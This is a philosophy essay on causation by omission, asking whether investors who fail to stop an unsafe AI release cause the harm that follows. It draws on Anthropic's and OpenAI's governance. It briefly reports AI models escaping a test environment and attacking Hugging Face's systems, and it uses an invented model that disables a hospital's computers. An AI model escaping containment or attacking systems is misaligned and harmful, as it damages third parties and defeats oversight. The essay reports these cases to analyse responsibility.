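# When an investor's inaction counts as a cause of harm by an AI lab

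## Why both a silent investor and a stranger seem to cause the harm

Causation by omission means that an event happens because someone did not do something. For example, a patient dies because nobody gave her insulin, or a basement floods because the owner never closed a valve. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are really causes, and about whose omissions count when many people could have stepped in. The same questions arise when an artificial intelligence (AI) company releases an unsafe system and an investor who could have stopped the release does nothing.

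McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, illustrates the difficulty with a plant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice or her plant, doesn't water it either. Most people would say that Barry's inaction caused the plant's death and Carlos's did not. Yet the plant would have lived if either man had watered it.

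If Barry's inaction was a cause and Carlos's was not, some difference between the two men must matter to causation. The obvious candidates are that Barry made a promise and that he was the natural person to do the watering. McGrath grants both and asks how either could be relevant. The promise determines what Barry owes Alice, but unwatered soil dries out at the same rate whether or not anyone promised to water it. Without some further difference between the two men, either both omissions are causes or neither is.

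### Omissions and the but-for test

An omission, as the word is used here, is someone's not doing a certain thing during a certain time, whether or not they ought to have done it. This is wider than the everyday sense, which suggests neglect. McGrath uses the word in this wider way, and so does Bernstein's survey *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, which also counts failures that involve no agent, such as the failure of rain to fall. Barry omits to water the plant if and only if he doesn't water it during the relevant period, and the same is true of Carlos. If "omission" meant a failure to do one's duty, Carlos would be excluded by definition, and we would still have no explanation of why he is not a cause.

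The usual test for whether an omission made a difference is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test. A harm depends on an omission if the harm would not have happened had the party done the omitted act. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis first defined the relation for pairs of distinct events that both occurred. One such event, e, causally depends on another, c, if and only if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis later extended the definition to absences, to cover cases like a gardener whose failure to water the plants kills them.

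To apply the test on Lewis's standard reading, we hold the past fixed until just before the moment in question, make the smallest change that brings in the missing act, and let events run on from there. We do not ask what upbringing would have made Barry more reliable. We imagine that he picks up the watering can, and the plant lives. The change is larger for Carlos, who has to get from Australia to Alice's windowsill, but the test depends only on what would have happened if he had watered the plant, and the plant would have lived.

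Lewis thought dependence was sufficient for causation but not always necessary. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds back on seeing her pull the trigger. If the first had not fired, the second would have, so the death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, but her shot plainly caused it. A party who fails the but-for test may therefore still be a cause, which will matter when several investors could each have objected and none did. In the plant example, the opposite problem may arise, because people who seem to have caused nothing pass the test.

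### The dilemma

McGrath draws the conclusion that either no omission causes anything, or far more omissions do than anyone believes.

Suppose first that passing the but-for test is enough to be a cause. Then Carlos caused the plant's death, and so did everyone else who could have watered it. Beebee (2004) gives the example of Flora, who regularly waters her neighbor's orchids as a favor and then stops, so that they die. The test correctly counts Flora as a cause, but it also counts the other neighbors and people on the far side of the world who neither know nor care about the orchids. By the same test, one cause of Maite's drinking her coffee in Mexico City is that Beebee did not shoot her before she put the kettle on, and one cause of your reading a page is that no lion is in the room. Each of us would be causally responsible for indefinitely many events all over the world.

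One could instead deny that omissions cause anything, but that would clear Barry as well as Carlos. There are respectable reasons for the denial. If all causes are events, Barry's not watering the plant is a poor candidate because it looks like the absence of an event. If a cause must pass something physical, such as energy, to its effect, nothing passed from Barry to the plant. But the denial also has odd results when more is at stake. Bernstein compares two levers. In one case, a weapon goes off and kills civilians if the agent presses the lever, and in the other, it goes off if the agent fails to press it. Knowing what the agent did lets us predict and explain the deaths equally well in both cases, and the agents are equally responsible, so it would be strange if only one of them had caused any deaths.

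As Beebee observes, both kinds of theory conflict with common sense. People believe that Jones, who failed to close the fire doors, was a cause of the fire, which is false on a theory without causation by omission. They also believe that Brown, who lives across the city and has no connection with the building, was not a cause, but a theory that relies on the but-for test alone implies otherwise. Philosophers have defended both kinds of theory, and McGrath tries to avoid the choice by making what counts as a cause depend partly on what is normal.

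One worry about the but-for test is that it treats countless people who merely failed to step in as causes. This is called the problem of profligate causes, a name that comes from Peter Menzies, who raised the problem in a 2004 chapter, *Difference-making in Context*. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, reports Menzies's name for it as "the problem of profligate causation", while Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, use the shorter form. "Profligate" describes someone who spends too freely, and the complaint is that Lewis's theory counts too many things as causes.

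Menzies was concerned with more than omissions. His first example is a man who smokes for years and develops lung cancer. The man would not have developed it if he had not smoked, but he also would not have developed it if he had no lungs or had never been born, and it is absurd to say that his birth caused his cancer. Common sense treats birth and lungs as background conditions, but the bare test does not distinguish these from causes. Menzies then argues that omissions make matters worse. If a plant dies because the gardener whose job is to water it fails to do so, the test also counts everyone else's failure to water it as a cause.

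The problem arises even if a harm can have several causes, because we still have to explain how to rule anyone out. Henne and colleagues point out that if two friends promise to water a plant and both forget, both failures can be causes. Likewise, calling an investor's silence a cause of some damage does not reduce the company's part in it or excuse another silent investor.

*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) notes that profligacy is a problem only if our ordinary judgments are roughly right about how much causation by absence there is. Someone could accept that all of humanity caused the plant's death, but would then have to explain why we name only Barry. The paper offers a rule that limits causation by absence for holes (such as a hole in the wall of the heart) and for some other missing pieces of matter, but takes no position on whether the rule extends to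 omissions, where a person fails to act.

### One release and five parties

An invented case brings the problem to investors. An AI lab tests a new model, and the model fails a safety test. The lab releases it anyway. The model then disables a hospital's computer systems. Five parties might have prevented this, and none of them did anything to stop the release:

- Ash is an investor with a contractual veto over model releases. A veto is a right to block a decision alone, whatever everyone else wants.
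- Birch is an investor with a board seat, meaning here the right to appoint one of the lab's seven directors, the people who vote on the company's major decisions. All seven voted for the release, Birch's appointee among them.
- Cedar holds a large stake in non-voting shares, which give their owner a part of the company's value and profits but no vote at shareholders' meetings. Cedar could have withheld its next payment to the lab.
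- Dale is a fund with 0.1% of the shareholders' votes.
- Eden is a rich stranger with no connection to the lab, who could have paid it to wait until the model passed the test.

Ash and Eden differ the most, but both of their omissions pass the but-for test. Assuming the lab honors its contracts, it would not have released the model if Ash had used the veto, and it would have waited if Eden had offered enough money. In either case, the hospital's systems would have kept running. If passing the test is enough to make an omission a cause, then Ash and Eden both caused the outage, and so did everyone else who had the money to buy a delay.

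Most people will want to describe the two differently. Eden looks like a bystander, someone who could have prevented the harm but had no particular duty or role that called for it. Ash looks more like Barry. But Barry had promised to water the plant, while a veto is on its face only a right to block a release, and having that right is not the same as promising to use it. Whether Ash was supposed to block this release depends on further facts, such as why the lab granted the veto and what else Ash agreed to.

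The other three investors are harder to classify, even under the but-for test. Six directors would still have voted for the release if Birch's appointee had voted against it. Dale has one vote in a thousand. If Cedar had withheld its payment, the lab might have stopped, or it might only have gone to another lender.

"Ash caused the outage" is shorthand for "Ash's not using the veto caused the outage." Baltimore defends treating what an omission causes as caused by the party responsible for the omission. When a lawn wilts because a gardener failed to water it, the failure is the gardener's. And if moral responsibility for a result requires some causal responsibility for it, there has to be a way to connect a result caused by an omission to a person.

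### Cause, blame and liability

People often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether the investor caused the harm, whether it is to blame, and whether it is legally liable, so that a court could order it to pay.

An investor can be a cause of harm without being to blame. Suppose the lab had forged the test report and Ash could not have found out. Ash's not using the veto might still be a cause of the outage, but blaming Ash would be unfair. An investor can also deserve blame without having caused the harm. If Dale knew about the failed test and welcomed the release because it would raise the share price, we might think badly of Dale even after learning that 0.1% of the votes could not have changed anything.

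Liability depends on rules besides causation. Courts commonly make employers pay for damage that their employees do at work, even where the employer did nothing wrong. They also reject claims against people who could easily have prevented an injury, because those people had no legal duty to act. The law does use causation to attribute responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats what the law means by causation as an open question. A judge's finding that an investor did or did not cause a loss is therefore weaker evidence about the ordinary notion of a cause than it may seem.

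The three questions are still connected. McGrath holds that causation and responsibility are linked in some way that is hard to spell out. For example, Barry is responsible for the plant and Carlos is not, and this seems to have something to do with Barry's omission being the cause. This link makes it easy to reason in the wrong direction. Someone who already blames Ash will be inclined to call Ash a cause for that reason alone, and will then justify the blame by saying that Ash caused the harm.

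To judge a particular investor, we first ask whether it could have stopped the harm, and then whether not acting can cause anything at all. If it can, we need a rule that separates the investor from the bystander, and we have to decide which duties that rule can depend on. If several investors stayed silent, we compare them. We can then check the verdict against experiments on how people judge causes and against court decisions.

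## Find out who could have stopped the harm

To find out whether an investor could have stopped a harm, we need to know what the investor could have done and how the lab would have responded. The investor's options depend largely on the lab's charter and contracts, which we can sometimes read. Working out how the lab would have responded usually takes some guesswork.

### Running the but-for test on an investor

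The first step is to identify the decision that led to the harm and the date the lab made it, which can be hard because a harm often follows from several decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's governance, traced the events. On June 27, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 4, the models crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the models later got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. To ask whether someone could have stopped the attack, we first have to choose which decision to examine, such as the advice of June 27 or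 the decision to resume testing on July 7. Neither was a decision to release a model, so a right to block releases might not have helped.

The date also matters because powers change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trust would at first elect one of five directors. By October 2026, it could elect four of seven, so the directors it chose could outvote the others, which a single director could not have done in 2023.

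Next, we find out what the investor could have done about the decision. The main documents are the charter, which creates the company's classes of shares, and the company's agreements with its investors, which are often private. We look in them for a right the investor could have used to stop the decision. A right to block a sale of the company does not cover a model release, and a right to be notified of a release does not let the investor stop it. We also check whether the investor can use the right alone, since many rights belong to a whole class of shares, whose holders have to act together.

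An investor can pass the but-for test without any such right, as Eden does. But rights are useful evidence that an investor could have stopped the harm, because a lab will normally obey a valid veto, whereas it can ignore a letter of complaint.

Finally, we ask what the lab would have done if the investor had acted. It might have found another funder, asked again a month later or released the model through a partner. Useful evidence includes how much cash the lab had, whether other funders were waiting and how the lab had treated earlier objections. Often we can give only a probability.

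Some acts would only have delayed the harm. If the lab would have released the same unsafe model a month later, the hospital's systems would have failed a month later. Whether the investor could have prevented the harm then depends on how we describe the harm. The investor could have prevented the outage on that day, but the hospital would still have lost its systems to the same model. The broader description is usually better, because on the narrow one anybody who could have held up the release for a day could have prevented the harm. But a delay can prevent the harm entirely if the lab would have used the time to fix the fault. We should choose a description before running the test, or we may pick whichever one gives the verdict we wanted.

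### What investors can usually block

Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, usually negotiate for consent rights, which are promises that the company will not do certain things unless the investors agree. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, publishes model documents that lawyers often use as a starting point. Under its model charter, the company needs the investors' consent before it sells or dissolves itself, changes the charter to their disadvantage, issues shares that rank equal to or ahead of theirs, pays dividends, borrows above a set limit or changes the size of the board.

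These rights protect the investors' money. If the company failed, holders of higher-ranking shares would be paid before the investors. A sale at a low price could leave the investors with little, and a new charter could take away their other rights. A product release does none of this directly. Companies also release products often, and managers would find it hard to run the business if they had to ask the investors each time.

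Consent usually comes from the holders of a set share of the preferred stock, the class that venture investors buy. An investor with a tenth of that stock normally can't block anything alone, because the other holders can consent over its objection.

The association's model investors' rights agreement comes closer to covering a release. It includes an optional list of actions that need approval from directors elected by the investors, such as changing the company's main business or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. For a lab that sells access to its models, releasing another one is ordinary business. Giving away a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, might need approval, depending on the list's wording.

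Anthropic's charter followed a similar pattern before the company went public. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported in October that preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. The charter gave the investors' director only one special power, which was to decide whether certain share issues triggered investors' protections against dilution. An earlier charter went further, requiring the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors for matters listed in a secret agreement. loops thinks that another private agreement probably still gave the director some powers. A charter with no veto over releases is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that investors lacked one.

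### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that an American company files before it sells shares to the public, describes its new share structure and was filed on October 26. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, repeats the main terms.

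The seven co-founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. These include the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never more than 49.9% of the total. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote." But if no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders in effect decide. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days.

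Shareholders' votes rarely affect a model's release, because executives and staff decide when to deploy it and the board oversees the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board through its own Class T share, which gives it no vote on general matters and no claim to profits.

Reports differ on whether the trust can do more than choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a weaker arrangement in which the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and the board would make the important decisions. loops also found notice rights in the later charter, for example over the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and assumes that the trust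 could then act through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic's S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The narrower account is more likely to be right because it comes from Anthropic's own documents, though the Journal may have been referring to unpublished terms.

On the narrower account, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade their directors or replace them with people who would vote against it. They might manage this if the board debated the release for a month, but not if executives approved it in an afternoon.

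The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Before saying that these two could have stopped a release, we would need to know whether the committee can overrule management or only advise the board.

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires one. The shares have the same economic rights as Class A shares. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A, and the buyer would gain votes that Amazon never had. Investors also no longer have their own seat on the board, because the founders and the trust together can now elect every director.

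Stockholders can also change the trust. In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to need the trustees' agreement, but it let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders make changes without that agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the new share structure, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. If votes under the trust agreement count as they now do on general matters, stockholders cannot reach a supermajority without the founders.

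Employees also have a limited role. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the trust's four board seats is a "designated" seat. If the trust names someone to it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees vote. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The designated seat may explain how, since the founders elect three of the seven directors and a fourth would make a majority.

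### Who holds power at OpenAI

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. The Foundation says it controls the business and owns a significant stake in it. Its control comes from special shares called Class N, which are very different from Anthropic's shares of the same name. They give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the business's directors, and it can also remove them.

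Not For Private Gain lists what the business may not do without the Foundation's written approval: change its mission, sell or merge material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, create other shares that vote on directors, or change its charter to the Foundation's detriment. Most of these approval rights resemble an ordinary investor's, and the list does not include model releases.

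The power over releases comes from a separate term, one of the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the terms published by Delaware News (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce risks, including by halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also limits what directors may consider in safety decisions, but this is a duty rather than a further power to block anything.

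The committee's power is the closest real counterpart to Ash's veto. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the business would obey the committee, but weaker evidence that the committee could prevent a particular harm, because OpenAI has not disclosed why the committee wanted the delays or what changed before the models came out.

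OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as matters of safety and security. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. They may therefore never have heard about the decision to resume testing on July 7. If they could have ordered a halt and the business would have obeyed, their inaction still passes the but-for test. Their ignorance would affect whether to blame them, just as Ash's would if the lab had forged its test report.

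Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, but neither it nor any other outside shareholder can appoint directors, because only the Foundation has that power. Microsoft also has commercial contracts with OpenAI, and anyone judging its part in a particular release would have to check whether those contracts give it a right to stop the release.

A large stake thus doesn't necessarily give an investor a veto, and someone with a small stake can still have a lot of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, but he and the other six founders together control most of the general votes. The size of a stake shows how much an investor stands to gain or lose, but not what the investor can stop.

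### Pressure without a right

A party with no right to stop a release may still have leverage, because the lab needs something from it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and some of its suppliers are also its investors. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and, in November 2026, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after it bought about $10 billion of shares at the time of the offering.

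Whether such leverage would have stopped a release depends on what the lab could do without the supplier or funder. Anthropic could probably have replaced Google's remaining $10 billion. Zinner gives Anthropic's own estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from selling shares, and Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand before any sale. Computing power may be harder to replace at short notice, so a supplier that cut it off might have a better chance of delaying a release. But a supplier under contract can't stop deliveries without risking a lawsuit, and an investor that has promised money on certain conditions can lawfully withhold it only if the lab fails to meet them. Breaking a contract might still have prevented the harm, and the but-for test counts that possibility too.

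Informal pressure can also override a formal right. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts how Altman returned four days later, after employees threatened to leave and investors applied heavy pressure, while most of the directors who had voted to remove him were departing. The investors had no vote on the board's decision, yet they helped to reverse it. They may not have succeeded without the employees, however. Investors also seem more likely to unite to bring back a successful chief executive than to stop a profitable release.

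### The five parties

In the invented case, the decision is the release and the harm is the hospital's outage. The table applies the test to the most obvious thing each party could have done.

| Party | What it could have done | Would the harm still have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Used its veto | No, if the lab honors its contracts |
| Birch | Persuaded its appointee to vote against the release | Yes, because six of the seven directors would still have voted for it |
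| Cedar | Withheld its next payment | Only if the lab could have managed without the money |
| Dale | Voted its shares against the lab's management | Yes, because it has 0.1% of the votes and shareholders don't decide on releases |
| Eden | Paid the lab to wait until the model passed the test | No, if the offer was large enough |

Ash's answer could change if the veto only postponed releases. If it lapsed after 30 days and the lab would then have released the model unchanged, Ash could have delayed the harm but not prevented it. With a permanent veto, Ash could have kept refusing until the model was safe.

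For Cedar, we would need to look at the lab's accounts. If the lab had enough cash for two years, a missing payment would have made little difference. If it needed the money that month to rent the computers that run the model, it might have had to call off the release. Withholding a payment due after the outage would have been useless, though an earlier threat to withhold it might have worked.

Birch's case invites a common error, which is to assume that someone who could have objected would have prevented the harm. Birch's appointee could certainly have objected. To defeat the release, though, the appointee would have needed three other directors to vote against it as well. Perhaps three of them had private doubts and were waiting for someone to speak up, in which case an objection could have prevented the outage. We would need evidence for this, such as messages between the directors or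 their votes on earlier releases. (The reverse worry, that several silent parties may each escape because none was decisive, needs separate treatment.)

So the table seems to rule out Birch and Dale, and perhaps Cedar, but only for the acts it lists. Birch and Dale might also have had the money to do what Eden could have done. If Birch could have paid the lab to wait, then its not paying passes the test even though its appointee's vote does not. Any of the five could have warned the hospital, which might then have disconnected its systems before the model reached them. To rule out a party entirely, we would have to show that nothing it could have done would have prevented the harm, which is hard to show for any party that had money or could have warned the hospital.

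Eden therefore remains a possible cause, like Carlos in the plant example. The lab's price does matter, because few strangers could afford to pay a company of Anthropic's size to delay a release. In practice, mainly governments, rival companies and the very rich could do so. This excludes most strangers for the wrong reason. A rich stranger would be a possible cause of the outage and a poor one would not, although neither had anything to do with the release.

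We could exclude Eden by considering only acts that a party had some right or role to perform. Ash would remain because it had a veto. But the but-for test doesn't include this restriction, so anyone who adds it is assuming that rights or roles matter to causation and needs to justify that assumption.

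## Decide whether not acting can cause anything

Either Ash or Eden could have prevented the outage, so the but-for test treats them alike. We can accept this result by saying that neither caused the outage, because not acting never causes anything, or that both did, but we usually have no reason to mention Eden. Neither answer relies on a norm (a standard for what usually happens or ought to happen), so neither has to explain how a contract could affect what caused a computer failure.

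### Denying that omissions are causes

Dowe argues in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* that a cause needs a physical link to its effect. He explains this link using conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, whose total stays the same when objects interact. An object that carries a conserved quantity along its path is a causal process. Two objects interact causally when their paths cross and they exchange some of that quantity. If someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from their hand to the glass. If they don't throw one, nothing travels from them to the window, so on this theory they don't cause it to stay intact.

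The lab's release looks like the thrown rock. It put the model on computers that sent signals to the hospital's machines, and each signal carried energy. Nothing similar ran from Ash or Eden to the hospital, so neither caused the outage.

Dowe still thinks that omissions matter, and he calls their relation to harm "quasi-causation." An omission quasi-causes a harm if some real process caused the harm and the omitted act would have prevented it by interfering with that process. Ash's veto would have interfered with the release, so its omission quasi-caused the outage. But Eden's payment would also have interfered with the release, so its omission was a quasi-cause too. Quasi-causation is therefore about as widespread as but-for dependence, and Dowe doesn't try to restrict it. He compares a man who doesn't report what he knows about a planned terrorist attack with a man who wasn't in the pub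 where he would have overheard the plot. Both omissions are quasi-causes, but we are more willing to call the first one a cause. Dowe suggests that this is because of what the first man knew and his apparent negligence.

Beebee denies causation by omission for another reason. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and an omission is not an event. Yet she accepts that the orchids died because Flora failed to water them. Following Lewis, she holds that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, which we can do without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a good explanation, though it doesn't pick out any particular shot. Similarly, when we cite Flora's failure, we say that the causal history of the orchids' death included no watering by her, and imply that if she had watered them, their roots would have taken up water and they would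 have lived. On this view, the outage happened because Ash didn't use the veto, but this omission did not cause it.

Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, also denies that absences are causes, but he allows that someone can bear some responsibility for a harm by failing to prevent it. He discusses an Alabama case from the 1890s in which a judge named Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned a man named Ross of an attack by the Skeltons, who then shot Ross dead. Moore considers Tally less responsible for the death than the Skeltons. He then imagines that Tally had sent the warning himself, then changed his mind and called it back. Moore thinks Tally would in that case have been no more responsible than anyone else who could have saved Ross and did nothing.

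By the same reasoning, an investor that announced a veto and withdrew it before the lab responded would be no more responsible than one that never announced a veto. But Eden could also have saved the hospital and did nothing. If merely failing to prevent a harm makes someone a little responsible for it, Eden bears some responsibility too, and we need something else, such as a duty, to explain why Ash bears more.

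### Guns and beheadings

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who debated Dowe on this question, objects that many ordinary causes work through absences. In a typical gun, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring then drives a pin into the cartridge. The energy that drives the pin comes from the spring, and the shooter's finger only removes what was holding the spring back. Philosophers call this double prevention, which means bringing something about by removing or stopping what would have prevented it. A beheading also works this way, since it cuts off the blood supply and the brain dies for lack of oxygen. If absences can't be links in a causal chain, pulling a trigger doesn't cause a gun to fire, and beheading someone doesn't cause their death.

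The same problem could arise in our invented case, depending on how the model disabled the hospital's systems. Suppose it blocked messages from a central server to the ward computers, which locked themselves when no message arrived. The lab's release would then have led to the outage through an absence of messages, so by Dowe's standard it would only have quasi-caused the outage. If the model had instead overwritten the computers' files, the release would have been a real cause. It would be odd if the lab's causal role depended on this technical detail. In the blocked-message version, anyone who used Dowe's standard in the hope of clearing only Ash and Eden would also clear the lab.

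Dowe accepts consequences like these. He says that even holding a woman's head under water only quasi-causes her death, because it works by keeping oxygen from her. Calling it a cause, he says, is like saying the sun rises, which is good enough for everyday use but not literally true. We often can't tell whether a process includes an absence, and we rarely need to in practice. Dowe also suggests that quasi-causation may track moral responsibility as well as causation does. If it does, Ash can't escape responsibility on the ground that its omission was only a quasi-cause.

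Moore instead tries to keep beheading as a cause of death. He says that whether a double prevention causes harm depends partly on how close the state it brings about is to the harm, and a severed head is very close to a death. He has no exact account of closeness, but takes some comfort that the philosopher Thomas Nagel once kept a different moral distinction despite a similar gap. Without such an account, it is hard to say how Moore would classify a release that locked the computers by blocking messages to them.

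Schaffer's examples don't directly show that Ash caused anything, because in each of them somebody acts before the absence occurs, and Ash never acted. Excluding Ash on this ground would require a reason why a causal chain may pass through an absence but not begin with one. The original reason for excluding Ash, that nothing physical connects an absence to what follows, doesn't justify this distinction, because it applies equally to the missing sear. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* examines other grounds for denying that absences can be causes, such as the wish to avoid adding strange entities to our account of the world, and finds them inadequate.

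### Does Carlos's omission explain the plant's death?

Beebee denies that Barry's omission caused the plant's death, and says people call it a cause because they confuse causing an event with explaining it. McGrath objects that, by Beebee's own standard, Carlos's omission explains the death just as well. From it we learn that the plant's history included no watering by Carlos, and that the plant would have lived if he had watered it. So if people called whatever explains a death its cause, they would also call Carlos's omission a cause, and they don't.

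McGrath made this objection to a 1999 draft, and Beebee answered it in the version published in 2004. She now says that "the orchids died because Flora failed to water them" and "the orchids died because you failed to water them" are both true, but that people mistake the second for a false explanation because it is unhelpful. Someone who asks why the orchids died often wants to know whom to blame, and naming you would mislead them. Similarly, Beebee says she attended a seminar because no polar bear attacked her, though that explanation would satisfy hardly anyone who asked.

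This answers McGrath's objection, but it now depends on people making two mistakes. They think Barry's omission caused the plant's death when it only explains it, and they wrongly deny that Carlos's omission explains the death too. The answer also doesn't preserve the link McGrath sees between causation and responsibility. If neither man's omission was a cause, Barry's responsibility for the death can't come from having caused it. Quasi-causation can't restore the link, because both men's omissions were quasi-causes.

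Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer all unsatisfactory. They would start from contrastive explanation, which tells us why one thing happened rather than another. This doesn't by itself separate Ash from Eden. If someone asks why the lab released the model rather than being blocked under its contracts, the answer is that Ash didn't use its veto. If they ask why the lab released the model rather than being paid to wait, the answer could be that Eden didn't pay. We would still need a reason to prefer one question to the other when deciding who caused the outage.

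### Counting all the omissions as causes

The opposite answer is that Ash and Eden both caused the outage, and so did everyone else whose omission passes the but-for test. It starts from the fact that we often explain serious harms by what was missing. Clarke's *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists* describes a February 2017 newspaper article that asked why people in four countries were facing starvation. One reason it gave was a lack of money, since the United Nations had barely 2 percent of the $5.6 billion it needed. This sounds like a causal claim. But any rich government could have supplied the rest, so if the lack of money was a cause, each rich government's not paying seems to be one too.

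Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, accepts that if absences cause anything, they cause far more than we normally mention. For example, the absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping us alive. We seldom say so because it is usually irrelevant, might suggest something false or is already known to everyone. Lewis likewise says that a man's birth really is a cause of his death, but is too obvious to mention. He is answering a complaint similar to that of Menzies, who thought it absurd to call a smoker's birth a cause of his cancer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett similarly wrote in 1995, in a passage that McGrath quotes, that truths about causes are generally worth stating only if the causes are significant, surprising or otherwise stand out.

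Lewis thinks this makes his task easier than his opponents', because he has to explain why we leave many true claims unsaid, whereas they have to explain why we make so many false ones. When discussing the outage, we would mention Ash because Ash's veto over releases is plainly relevant. If we mentioned Eden, listeners would assume Eden had some connection with the lab.

McGrath replies that people actively deny that someone like Carlos is a cause, rather than just not mentioning him. She contrasts this with an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone standing in front of a red British mailbox in good light wouldn't normally say that it looks red to them because, although true, this would suggest some doubt about its color. Alice, however, would say outright that Carlos's not watering the plant was not a cause of its death. McGrath admits that people sometimes have good reasons to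 say false things. A professor choosing a restaurant with hungry colleagues might say there is no Indian restaurant nearby, when there is one that bars philosophers, because the truth would take too long to explain. But it is hard to see what similar reason Alice would have for denying that Carlos was a cause.

McGrath's other point is that Alice sincerely believes that Carlos was not a cause. Rules of conversation can explain why people say things they don't believe, but they don't explain the beliefs themselves. Unlike Alice, someone who says "I don't like you, I love you!" is choosing words for effect and knows that they do like the other person.

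A defender of Lewis could say that Alice is wrong. People also deny that Caesar's birth caused his death, but they may change their minds when shown the chain of events that connects the two. McGrath thinks the comparison fails because Alice will agree that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it, and still deny that he was a cause. She is more likely to conclude that passing the but-for test isn't enough.

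Beebee also doubts that people merely keep quiet, although this gives her own view no advantage over Lewis's. She concedes that some people, if asked directly, might count the other neighbors' failures to water the orchids as causes. But the orchids would also have lived if a cow had got into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail, and she doubts that most people would call the absence of that event a cause. Psychologists have since tested predictions like hers about what people would say.

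The best answer open to Lewis's side is that every event has countless causes, so being one of them means very little, and we use blame to single out the ones that matter. But "you caused this" is normally an accusation, so when we ask Alice whether Carlos caused the plant's death, she thinks we are asking whether it was his fault. She rightly believes that it wasn't. Her mistake, if she makes one, is only about the word "cause." This would also explain why the but-for argument doesn't persuade her, since Carlos's being able to save the plant doesn't show that he was at fault.

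That answer weakens McGrath's point about belief, but it doesn't cover every case. In Beebee's example, a geranium survives a London winter because there is no frost. We would call the lack of frost a cause of its survival, but not the lack of a geranium-eating koala. Nobody is to blame for either absence, so blame can't explain the difference. Lewis's side would have to say that such a koala is too unlikely to be worth mentioning, which again explains only why we don't mention its absence. The answer is more convincing for investors, because Ash and Eden can both be blamed.

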